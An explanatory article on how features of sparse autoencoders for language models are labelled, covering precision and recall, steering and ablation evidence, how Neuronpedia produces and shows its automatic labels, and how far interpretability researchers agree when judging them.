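# Labelling sparse autoencoder features on Neuronpedia: how reliable the labels are and how word coincidences mislead

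## What does a label on a sparse autoencoder feature claim?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that expresses a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few components, called features, out of many thousands. Features have no names after training, so people or other language models look at texts on which a feature is active and write a short label for it, such as "starts with S" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Neuronpedia is a public website that lists the features of many SAEs with their labels and example texts. A reader can take a label to mean up to four different things about the feature, and good evidence for one may be no evidence for the others.

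### From text to features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Each layer then changes the vector, and the model uses the final result to predict the next token. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, compares such a vector to longitude and latitude because its numbers locate a point, though in a space with thousands of dimensions. A common word like "short" is usually a single token, so the model never receives its letters separately. If the model can still identify S as the first letter of "short", it learned this in training, and the vector should carry some trace of it.

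Many neurons, the units that do the computing inside a layer, seem to mix meanings, which makes it hard to find a single concept in one of them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. These directions overlap a little, which does limited harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

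Some researchers now dispute this. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates, as a working hypothesis, that roughly 90% of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. It found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. The dispute may matter less for SAEs, because many of them work on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Even Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition there.

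Let x be the model's vector for one token at one layer. An SAE processes it in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, W_enc, and adds a learned offset for each feature. The ReLU function then replaces every negative result with zero. Feature i therefore fires only when x points far enough along the direction in row i of W_enc to make the result positive, and that result is the feature's activation, f_i. The second line is the decoder. Each feature has a fixed direction, given by one column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation, then adds these together with a constant to get x̂, an approximation of x.

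Training pulls in two directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet by making the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖W_dec,i‖

The first term is the error of the copy. The second is a penalty on every active feature, proportional to its activation and to the length of its decoder direction, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Raising λ leaves fewer features active on each token but makes the copy less accurate. If λ is too low, so many features are active that they are hard to interpret. The largest of these SAEs had about 34 million features. In all of them, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the copy captured at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. Up to 35% of that variance may therefore not have been captured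 by any feature, labelled or not.

The formula does not reward a feature for matching a human concept. The label is somebody's separate claim that the feature matches one.

### Reading and writing

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) says that the encoder "reads from" the model's activity and determines whether a feature fires, while the decoder "writes into" that activity when the feature fires. A label based on the texts that make a feature fire describes what the encoder reads, and is at best a guess about what the decoder writes.

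One can inspect a feature's trigger and its effect without any texts. Comparing the feature's encoder direction with the model's input vectors shows which tokens tend to switch it on. Comparing its decoder direction with the model's output weights shows which tokens it makes more likely, called its promoted tokens. Liu and Deng did both for whole SAEs and counted the features whose top ten tokens formed a coherent group on each side. In Llama-3.1-8B, coherent features on the encoder side were plentiful in the first layers and almost gone after the first third of the model. On the decoder side, they started near zero and passed 50% at the last layer. In two Gemma 2 models, which use the same table of vectors for input and output tokens, the two counts were similar. How well a description of the trigger also describes the effect therefore depends on the model and the layer, and a label doesn't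 indicate this.

### Four claims

Someone who reads the label "starts with S" may understand any of these by it:

1. The feature fires on tokens that start with S.
2. It fires on nothing else.
3. It fires on all of them.
4. It makes the model act on the fact that a token starts with S, for instance when a user asks for the first letter of a word.

The first claim is very weak. A few example texts are enough to establish it, and even a feature that fired on every token would satisfy it.

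The second and third claims have standard measures. Precision is the share of a feature's firings that fit the label, and recall is the share of cases fitting the label on which the feature fires. (Bricken and colleagues call these specificity and sensitivity.) Suppose a text contains 1,000 tokens that start with S, and a feature labelled "tokens that start with S" fires on 900 tokens, 720 of which start with S. Precision is 720/900, or 0.80, and recall is 720/1,000, or 0.72. The feature fired on 180 tokens that don't fit the label and missed 280 that do.

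Researchers often combine the two numbers into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. In the example, F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.72 / 1.52, or about 0.76. F1 is a useful summary because it is low whenever either number is low, but it doesn't show which one is low. A feature that never fired wrongly but missed 39% of all S-words would also score about 0.76.

A label can name a surface property or a meaning, and we need to know which to test it fairly. A surface property belongs to the written form, such as the first letter, the ending, the exact word or a punctuation mark. Meaning is what stays the same when the wording changes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that a feature for a particular word need not stay active when that word is replaced, whereas a feature for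 a grammatical contrast should.

Templeton and colleagues give two examples. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, after they removed any English in parentheses. The Russian and Greek sentences do not contain the English spelling, so the English words alone cannot explain the firing. Another feature fired on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. It also fired on a division by zero, but not on typos in English prose, so "errors in code", the description the team chose, fits better than "typo". The team added that it had not shown that the feature covers all errors in code.

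### Precise features with gaps

Bricken and colleagues could measure precision unusually carefully for a feature that responds to Arabic script, because the script occupies known blocks of Unicode and a program can score how likely a token is to belong to it. Arabic-script tokens made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, a share roughly 600 times as large. That share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation exceeded 5, so a person who looks only at the strongest examples would see a nearly perfect feature. Bricken and colleagues reply, reasonably, that strong activations also affect the model's predictions most.

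The feature does not fire on all Arabic script. In a random sample, it did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the", and a different feature fired in exactly those places.

The label "starts with S" has the same problem. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied first letters in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. Feature 6510 in a layer 3 SAE detects tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Chanin and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption, in which a more specific feature fires instead of the general one on a particular word.

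The benchmark was a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity with the right answers supplied. No SAE feature did as well as the probe, so the features missed some of the information present in the activity. In SAEs with few active features per token, first-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall. In SAEs with many active features, they tended to have low precision and high recall. Two features from different SAEs can therefore have the same label even though one misses many of the tokens that fit it and the other activates on many that don't.

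Recall is harder to check than precision, and much harder when the label names a meaning. To estimate precision, one collects texts on which the feature fired and judges whether they fit the label. To estimate recall, one needs a fair sample of everything the label covers, including cases nobody thought of. Templeton and colleagues report having more difficulty with recall. They add that the feature may stand for something narrower than the label, in which case texts chosen to fit the label will often fail to activate it.

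### Firing and effect

The fourth claim needs a different kind of evidence, because even perfect precision and recall would show only that a feature accompanies a property. The two common experiments are ablation and steering. Ablation means setting a feature's activation to zero and recording how the model's output changes. Steering means raising or lowering a feature's activation to push the output towards or away from a concept.

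Templeton and colleagues distinguished between what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's behaviour. They showed that the code-error feature fires on many kinds of bug, but wrote that these tests did not establish any effect on behaviour. They then steered the model with the feature and found effects that matched its trigger. When they forced the feature up on a program with no bug, the model produced an error message. When they forced it down on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output that the program would have given without the bug.

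The text that activates a feature often doesn't match the feature's effect on the model's output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features in two Gemma 2 models two scores. The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens it promotes most. The output score measures how much more likely those promoted tokens become after a neutral opening when the feature is forced up. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 fires on spellings of "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Moderate steering with it gave no sign of the concept, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes forms of the word "hair", and steering with it produces fluent sentences about hair, but none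 of its most strongly activating tokens were among its top promoted tokens. The label "hair" would correctly describe this feature's effect but mislead readers about when it fires.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that, in general, no statistic of firing and behaviour on ordinary prompts, however many examples it draws on, can determine how a model will react to ablation or steering. Ordinary prompts show how the output varies as the internal activity moves in the directions it naturally takes, but ablation or steering may move it in a direction that no prompt ever does. Two models could therefore agree on every prompt and still react to the same edit by different amounts or in opposite directions.

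Guo and colleagues ablated single features across four pairs of models and SAEs and kept the cases where something changed. Predictions from a linear probe were right about the direction of the change in 17–35% of these cases, compared with 91–97% for predictions from the model's gradients, which directly measure how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the model. The probe did worse than a coin flip, probably in part because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature that fires elsewhere. In one example, which they chose afterwards as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that ranked first by its association with the answer barely changed that probability, while ablating the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

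Even a successful experiment can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer through a route the model had not been using before the edit, so the result showed nothing about how the model normally reached its answer. An experiment can also miss a feature that the model was using. If the model has two routes to the same answer, ablating a feature on one of them may change nothing.

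## What does Neuronpedia show, and where do its labels come from?

Most people who read a feature's label haven't experimented on the feature themselves. They look it up on Neuronpedia, which shows the label next to some of the evidence about when the feature fires and how it affects the model's output. The language model that wrote the label usually received only a little of either kind of evidence.

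### From a game to a database

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. It soon became a game in which players looked at the texts that activated a neuron most strongly and wrote an explanation, and a language model scored it. According to Lin's *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025), players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

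In early 2024 Lin dropped the game and rebuilt the site around SAEs, and the researcher Joseph Bloom set the direction. In *Announcing Neuronpedia*, Lin and Bloom (2024) offered to host other people's SAEs, because producing and storing pages for thousands of features was slowing researchers down. They acknowledged that the automatic labels were "not currently amazing". The site became open source in March 2025, so anyone can run a private copy with their own models and data. Lin then counted 11 models, more than 60 million features and similar items, and more than 50 million explanations.

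The site has since grown well beyond SAEs. The *Introduction* to Neuronpedia's current documentation lists 8.6 million neurons in 10 models and more than 36,000 attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) in 37 models. The site also has tools for steering a model and for tracing the steps it takes to reach an answer. The SAEs come from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, Fudan University and individual researchers.

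Visitors to Neuronpedia can search 50 million features and other vectors in two ways. They can enter a text and see which features fire on it, or they can search for labels similar in meaning to their query. The second method depends on accurate labels. Someone who searches for "deception" gets features whose labels are close in meaning to that word, even if the features respond to something else, and misses any deception feature with a wrong label.

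### What is on a feature page

Each feature has its own page, whose address consists of the model, the SAE and the feature's number. Feature 4490, for example, belongs to an SAE that Bloom trained on GPT-2 Small. This SAE works on the model's vectors as they enter layer 1. Layers are numbered from 0, so only one layer has processed the text by then.

The labels are at the top of the page, each above the names of the labelling method and the language model that wrote it. Feature 4490 has two labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "phrases or sentences containing the word 'misleading'", and GPT-4o mini wrote "terms associated with misinformation and misleading information". Both models used the same method, but the first label describes a word and the second a topic. Readers can use a button to choose a method and a model and generate another label.

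The page shows statistics and two lists of tokens below the labels. The density, 0.018% here, is the share of tokens on which the feature fires. If the site measured it on the page's own texts, which contain about 3.1 million tokens, the feature fired roughly 570 times. A histogram shows how many firings were weak and how many were strong. It is worth checking before the examples, since Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature was far less precise where it fired weakly.

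One of the two lists shows the promoted tokens, and the other shows the suppressed tokens, whose probability the feature's direction lowers most. Neuronpedia calls them positive and negative logits. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. Feature 4490 promotes "misled", "mislead" and "misleading" most, followed by words such as "deceive", "confuse" and "falsely". The tokens it suppresses, such as "dain", "DAY" and "Goal", have no obvious theme.

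Most of a typical page consists of top examples, which are snippets of text. Colour marks the tokens on which the feature fires, and a stronger colour means a higher activation. The reader can switch between a short excerpt and the full stored text. Because these examples come from the top of the activation range, they are poor evidence of the label's precision and no evidence of its recall.

The page also lists the features whose directions are most similar to this one's. If a feature for words that start with S doesn't fire on "short", the feature that fires there instead may be in this list. Readers can also comment on a feature or add it to a public list, but many features, including 4490, have no comments and appear in no public lists.

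Two tools let the reader collect new evidence. One is a box where anyone can type text to see where the feature fires. Lin and Bloom added it because top examples "can be misleading", and they called such tests crucial for checking one's understanding of a feature. The other is steering, which gives evidence about the feature's effect on the model's output, which the coloured examples don't show.

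### What a page can settle

The promoted tokens of feature 4490 fit either label, even though "deceive" and "falsely" are different words from "misleading". Promoted tokens show what the feature writes into the model's activity, while both labels are about what makes it fire. GPT-2 also uses the same table of vectors for the tokens it reads and the tokens it predicts, and related words tend to have similar vectors in that table. If the feature fired only on "misleading" and wrote a direction close to that word's own vector, it would probably promote "deceive" too.

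A reader could use the test box to choose between the topic label and the word label. If the feature did not activate on sentences about hoaxes and false rumours that avoid "misleading" and related words, the topic label would be too broad. Testing sentences with "misled" and "mislead" would show whether the word label is too narrow.

GPT-4o mini's labels are not always more topical than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. For feature 1536 of the same SAE, Neuronpedia shows a topic label from GPT-3.5 Turbo, "explanations or reasons given for events or situations", and a word label from GPT-4o mini, 'the term "explanation" in various contexts'.

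A label can also be ambiguous. Feature 33545 belongs to an SAE that the company Goodfire trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta. Its only label on Neuronpedia is "writing letters", which could refer to correspondence or to the alphabet. Its top ten promoted tokens are all forms of "letter", including "LETTER", "_letter" and "(letter", so the feature's direct effect is to make that word more likely. The top ten include no single characters such as "A" and no words such as "Dear" or "Sincerely".

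The list doesn't show whether the feature concerns letters of the alphabet or letters people send, because both are spelled the same. I would put no weight on the suppressed tokens either. They include "Telephone", "Newspaper", "Messaging" and "callers", which could mean that the feature separates letters from rival means of communication, and so concerns correspondence. They could equally mean that it suppresses words about communication in general, and so concerns the alphabet. The effects are also small, around 0.08 to 0.10 against 0.70 for "letter", and the same list includes "bumper" and "Sketch".

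The remaining evidence comes from the example texts and the two tools. Testing the feature on a request for a letter to a landlord and a question about the first letter of a word would show which senses of "letter" activate it. Steering would show whether the feature makes the model write about post or about spelling.

### What the labelling model receives

The labelling methods differ mainly in what they give the language model. The oldest in wide use on the site, oai_token-act-pair, comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to write and score explanations of neurons. The labelling model receives the top examples as a list of tokens with their activations and describes what the strongly activating tokens have in common. It does not receive the promoted tokens.

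The choice of labelling model can change the label considerably. Neuronpedia's page for the *oai_token-act-pair* method lists recent labels, including several for feature 3553 of an SAE for Gemma 2B. GPT-4o mini labelled the feature as economic agreements or negotiations, GPT-4o as "names of places or locations", and GPT-4 Turbo as locations and proper nouns in general. At least one of these labels must be seriously wrong or incomplete.

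A second method, *eleuther_acts_top20*, comes from the research group EleutherAI. It has a language model explain the top 20 texts that activate a feature. EleutherAI estimated that processing 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The labels can run to dozens of words. One on Neuronpedia takes about 40 words to describe the suffix "-ers", with "manufacturers" and "insurers" as examples and a note on "-er" in words like "torturer". A reader can check a label like that more easily than a one-word label because it specifies what should and should not count.

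Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced np_max-act-logits partly to get shorter labels and partly to use evidence that the older methods left out. The labelling model receives four things:

- the token with the highest activation in each example
- the token that comes immediately after it
- the feature's ten most promoted tokens
- a window of 24 tokens around each peak

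Lin's examples come from transcoders for the model Gemma 2 2B. A transcoder is a close relative of an SAE that learns to reproduce what a layer computes, and it too consists of features. For one feature the older method gave a mixture of locations, political words and code. The new one gave "cities", because all the top promoted tokens were cities. (A simpler version, np_max-act, leaves the promoted tokens out.)

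If the tokens after the peaks share a pattern, the label takes the form "say X". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the older method, had labelled one feature "citation numbers". The new method labelled it "say 8" because the next token was "8" in every example. Lin presents this as a success, and the label does describe the texts accurately. But "say 8" also sounds like a claim about the feature's effect, and the examples don't show that the feature made the model predict an 8. By Lin's own account, its top promoted tokens had nothing to do with the number 8. The label may still be right, since an effect through later layers could be missing from the promoted tokens, but only steering or ablation could establish that.

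Lin also warned that the method might miss subtle patterns in longer texts, since it relies on short lists, though no clear case had turned up. A more immediate problem is that short labels can be hard to interpret. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* shows two labels for the same feature of Gemma 2 2B, both with the snippet "non-consecutively included" from a medical text. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con", a piece of spelling, while GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech", a broad subject. Neither label comes with an explanation.

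The labels for feature 33545 and many other recent ones come from np_acts-logits-general. This method supplies the same kinds of evidence but gives fewer instructions and examples, leaving more to the labelling model. The site recommends it for models at least as capable as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The example texts and the promoted tokens can suggest different labels. For a feature of Gemma 3 27B on Neuronpedia, this method produced a label about developing dashboards, while the list of top promoted tokens begins with "VIDED", "Resol" and "Resolved". Presumably the example texts were about dashboards. The promoted tokens may have influenced the label for feature 33545 more, but "writing" is not among them, so that word came from the texts or from the labelling model's own guess. Neither page records which evidence the labelling model used.

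Sometimes the labelling model finds no pattern. Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* shows that a variant of OpenAI's method that adds the promoted tokens has produced labels such as "unclear" and "seemingly random tokens in running text". These are some of the more helpful labels on the site, because readers can see that the model found no pattern.

A newer method uses a natural language autoencoder instead of example texts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built this autoencoder from two language models that they trained together. The verbalizer describes a model's internal activity in words, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activity from that description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave the verbalizer the vector of a single SAE feature instead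 of a model's activity, and the description sometimes matched the feature's top examples.

They called this "super unscientific" and wrote that they had no idea why it sometimes works. Caution is warranted because the verbalizer learned from whole vectors of activity, each of which typically combines many features, so a lone feature is an unusual input for it. It can also confabulate, producing a fluent but false description. Still, the method takes little compute and avoids the arbitrary choices involved in writing a prompt for a labelling model. Agreement between its label and one from example texts would be mildly reassuring, because the two start from different evidence.

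### Who wrote a label, and who checked it

People wrote very few of these labels. Even if all 10,000 or so explanations from the game had been about SAE features, they would have made up about one in 5,000 of the site's explanations in March 2025. In November 2026 Neuronpedia announced 1.3 million community explanations on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, but they came with its new collection of neurons.

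The page usually shows where a label came from. For example, one label for feature 2014 of an OpenAI SAE for GPT-2 Small has the note "Explanation Uploaded by User". This label lists phrases such as "end with" and "take a turn", while GPT-4 Turbo's label beside it more abstractly describes "transitions or changes in a scene or narrative". The note is the best sign on the page that a person wrote the label, but users can also upload text that a model wrote.

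On one Neuronpedia page, "Triggered by" and a username come after the names of the labelling method and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the user requested the label and Claude wrote it. Other labels have no recorded origin. Neuronpedia lists their type as "unknown" and their likely source as an outside import. Examples include "say ic" and "author initials", which label features of the model Qwen3 1.7B.

Neuronpedia does not require a label to pass any test before it appears. For example, its *np_acts-logits-general* method calls for a label of 3 to 20 words, but for feature 262094 of a Gemma 3 27B transcoder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced many hundreds of words of reasoning about whether "Lookout", "locked" and "DIAG" had anything in common. The reasoning repeatedly reverses itself and breaks off unfinished, and the site stored all of it as the label. A length limit would have caught this, but not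 a short label that was wrong.

Checks after publication are optional. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, an older documentation page, says that users can vote for labels and add their own, and that some labels are scored by a language model. One current score, described on Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, depends on whether a judge model can use the label to tell if the feature should fire on marked tokens. Both labels for feature 2014 show "No Scores".

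The test box is the most direct check on a label, but Neuronpedia does not store one-off activation tests. If someone types in ten sentences and finds that a label is wrong, the next visitor will still see the same label, with no sign that it is wrong, unless the first visitor left a comment or a better label.

Labels can also change. In November 2025, Neuronpedia replaced many of its Gemma Scope labels using a new general method that it had tested with models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The announcement, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, covers selected layers of three models. A paper from 2024 may therefore quote a label that is no longer on the page. When citing a label, it helps to record the method, the labelling model and the date along with the feature's number.

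### The texts behind the page

Every top example comes from a fixed collection of texts, which the page names under "Configuration". The collections differ greatly in size:

| Page | Source of texts | Number and length of texts | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, feature 4490 | OpenWebText (web pages) | 24,576 of 128 tokens | 3.1 million |
| Llama 3.3 70B, feature 33545 | LMSYS-Chat-1M (chatbot conversations) | 10,000 of 128 tokens | 1.3 million |
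| Gemma 3 27B, feature 84955 | LMSYS and OASST1 (chatbot conversations) | 238,145 of 512 tokens | 122 million |

A feature that fires on one token in a million would have about one example on the Llama page and about 120 on the Gemma page. Any label based on one example is a guess, and if there are no examples, the reader cannot tell whether the feature responds to something rare or never fires.

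The label also depends on the kind of text the examples come from. Suppose that feature 33545 fires on both meanings of "letter". People probably ask chatbots for cover letters and letters of complaint more often than they ask about the alphabet, so correspondence could fill the top examples even if the feature responded equally to both meanings. The label would then reflect what people write to chatbots as much as what the feature does. If the text came from spelling lessons, the top examples could be mostly about the alphabet instead.

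The snippets are also short. In English, 128 tokens are roughly 100 words, and the model receives nothing from before the snippet begins. A feature that depends on something several pages earlier, such as a promise that a character made in the first chapter of a novel, cannot fire for the right reason. The Gemma texts are four times as long, but this helps people reading the page more than it helps the labelling model, because np_max-act-logits and np_acts-logits-general both pass on only 24 tokens around each peak, out of 128 or 512. The runaway label for feature 262094 lists ten peak tokens. If that number is typical, the labelling model based its answer on about 240 tokens of text.

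## How do people label features by hand, and how far do they agree?

Someone who labels a feature by hand can use far more evidence than the 240 or so tokens that a labelling model may receive. They can read weak activations as well as strong ones, test the feature on new text and steer the model, which can lead to a more careful label. But experts often disagree about whether a label fits, and careful labels can get worse scores than crude ones.

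### The procedure

Parkhamchuk and Payne, two researchers in the SPAR research programme, built an AI agent that investigates a feature in the way a researcher on Neuronpedia would. In outline, the steps are:

1. Read the top examples and the promoted tokens.
2. Guess what makes the feature fire.
3. Read examples with weaker activations and see whether the guess still holds.
4. Type in text that should activate the feature, and text that should not.
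5. Steer the model with the feature to see what it does to the output.
6. Rewrite the label wherever the guess failed, and test again.

The third step is easy to skip because the top examples often look clean and seem sufficient for a label. But in the SAE that Parkhamchuk and Payne studied, weaker activations made up more than 98% of all firings and were much noisier. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same thing in neurons, many of which seem to have a single meaning until one reads the weaker activations.

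Researchers can sample a feature's weaker activations in more than one way. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 bands of equal width and drew examples evenly from them. Another option is to sort the activations by strength and split them into groups of equal size. Since most activations are weak, groups of equal size better show what the feature usually does, while bands of equal width show more of the strong activations, which tend to affect the output most.

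The fourth step needs text that could prove the guess wrong. One of Parkhamchuk and Payne's features fired on text about video recordings used as evidence, so "video" was a natural first guess. More sentences about video evidence would have fitted that guess, so the agent tried sentences about music videos instead. These showed that the word "video" alone did not make the feature fire. The agent could also write pairs of sentences that differed only in the supposed trigger, or look for odd cases that would contradict the current label.

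Revising a label can help explain a feature that at first seems uninterpretable. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* describes AI agents that refined their labels using feedback from the feature's activations. On features that are hard to interpret, their labels gave 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing automatic methods. The agents also explained some features that the researchers had found opaque, including one for parallels between concepts. However, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent sometimes found the right label halfway through and then refined it into a worse one. On one feature, it reworded the label 45 times to gain 2% on a score, without investigating the feature further.

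### Where research still relies on people

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trusted no measure of interpretability more than human judgement. One of the team rated 412 activation bands from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. The rater first formed an interpretation from the activations and the promoted tokens, then awarded points for:

- confidence in the interpretation (0–3)
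- how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it (0–5)
- how well the promoted tokens fitted it (0–3)
- how specific it was (0–3)

A rater could give one further point if some promoted tokens didn't fit but had clearly weaker effects than those that did. This point wasn't available when all the promoted tokens fitted, so the maximum was 14. The median score was 12 for bands from features and 0 for bands from neurons, where the rater typically could not form a hypothesis at all. This large difference is good evidence that the features were easier to interpret than the neurons. It is much weaker evidence that the interpretations were right, because the rater was scoring their own guesses and nobody else rated the same bands.

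Much of today's hand labelling is for attribution graphs, which show the steps a model took to reach one output on one prompt. The nodes are features, and the links are their effects on each other. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) labelled the features in their graphs by hand. They sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable, though they gave no figures. Features that respond to or promote particular words were the easiest to label. Features in the middle layers took more work, and for these the team also looked at which other features they were connected to.

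The team then grouped features into what they call supernodes. In one example, the model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and wrote "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, and all three features increased the activation of the same later features, so the team treated them as one unit.

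A hand label in such a graph often describes only what a feature does on one prompt. In another graph, the group labelled Michael Jordan includes a feature that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on his name. "Michael Jordan" would be a bad label for that feature on a Neuronpedia page, but it may be reasonable in the graph if the feature helps the model connect Jordan to basketball. Ameisen and colleagues tested such claims by suppressing whole groups of features and checking whether later groups and the output changed as expected from the graph.

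This work takes a researcher one to two hours per graph, according to Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. *ADAG* (2026) points out that because earlier grouping was entirely manual, it is unclear in advance what properties a good group of features, or supernode, should have.

Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini describe and group the features, and compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model had to use a group's description to pick out its member from ten features. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human groups and 80.8% for automatic groups of roughly similar size. In the other test, it had to pick out the texts that activate a group, and the results were almost equal, at 81.8% and 81.7%.

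I don't think this shows that the automatic groups are better. GPT-5 mini sorted the features by their written descriptions, and the first test gives higher scores to groups of features with similar descriptions. People also use each feature's layer and position and the links between features, none of which the automatic method uses. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers had already found.

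### How far experts agree

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, measured agreement between three interpretability researchers, but on judging labels and not on writing them. The researchers had between one and three years of experience in the field. Each spent about two hours on an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. For each feature they could read example texts from across the activation range and labels by three language models. They then had to choose one of five verdicts:

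- The labels fit the feature.
- The labels miss a surface property, such as a shared piece of a word.
- The labels miss a shared context, such as a topic or tone.
- The feature has no coherent pattern to label.
- The feature and another one divide a single concept at an arbitrary boundary.

Nobody could review all 16,384 features by hand in two hours. The experts gave final verdicts on 88, 85 and 106 features, and a classifier trained on each expert's verdicts predicted the rest.

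Agreement between pairs of experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.481 to 0.663. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each verdict. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If chance agreement were 40%, kappas of 0.481 and 0.663 would mean the two people agreed on about 69% and 80% of features.

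These kappas are rough because they presumably come from features that both members of a pair judged by hand, and the pairs had only 16, 25 and 18 such features. With 16 features, one changed verdict could move kappa by about 0.1. The software also steered the experts towards ambiguous features, so agreement on a random sample might be higher.

The experts disagreed mainly about how strict to be. Where one accepted the labels, another found no coherent pattern in the feature, so better wording would not resolve their disagreement.

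Kim and colleagues also compared the verdicts with a reference set of 233 features. A team member and the language model Claude Opus 4.8 judged these features separately, and the team member then consulted the model's reasons before settling on final verdicts. The team does not treat these final verdicts as ground truth, so the comparison measures agreement with one more judge, who had more time and the model's help.

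The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five verdicts. It gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones, and two of the five were rare, with 16 and 11 features in the reference set. The experts' hand verdicts scored 0.60, 0.65 and 0.63. The classifiers' verdicts scored 0.23 to 0.29, which lowered the score for each expert's whole session to between 0.37 and 0.41. A baseline that used automatic scores and no human judgement scored 0.36.

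Pooling all three sessions raised the result to 0.62. Most of the gain came from replacing the classifiers' guesses with an expert's hand verdict, a net improvement of 158 verdicts. Majority voting, which let the experts correct each other's mistakes, added only 9. The pooled result is only about as good as one expert's hand verdicts.

People were much better than the baseline at recognizing features with no coherent pattern. The experts' sessions identified 67–87% of the features classified this way in the reference set. The baseline identified 10% and rated 58% of them well explained. It is useful for a person to check for this, because an automatic label can look sensible even when the feature has no coherent pattern.

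Agreement was higher on a simpler question. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked two researchers with SAE experience to rate descriptions of how a feature's trigger relates to its effect. For instance, a feature might fire on words about cats and promote words like "cute". The researchers rated 40 features without seeing each other's ratings or the automatic scores. On whether a description was good enough, one agreed with the automatic judge on 95% of features and the other on 92.5%, so they disagreed with each other on at most five of the 40. But they chose between two verdicts instead of five, and the percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

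### Reading the machine's label first

The order in which people read the evidence may affect their verdicts. In Kim and colleagues' study, one expert read a summary of the automatic labels before the example texts. For feature 10361, the summary was "missing". The expert looked for that pattern in the examples, found few matches and decided the labels needed revision. The expert then looked more closely, saw that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the verdict. The same happened with two more features.

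This is anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their later judgement towards it. Here it made the expert too harsh on the machine's label, although one might expect it to make people too lenient. The summary apparently led the expert to search too literally.

The other two experts formed a guess from the examples first and showed no such effect. One of them still found the automatic labels useful. This expert couldn't find any concept in the examples for feature 582, so they took "careful examination of records" from the summary as a candidate, checked it against the examples, and rejected it because several didn't fit.

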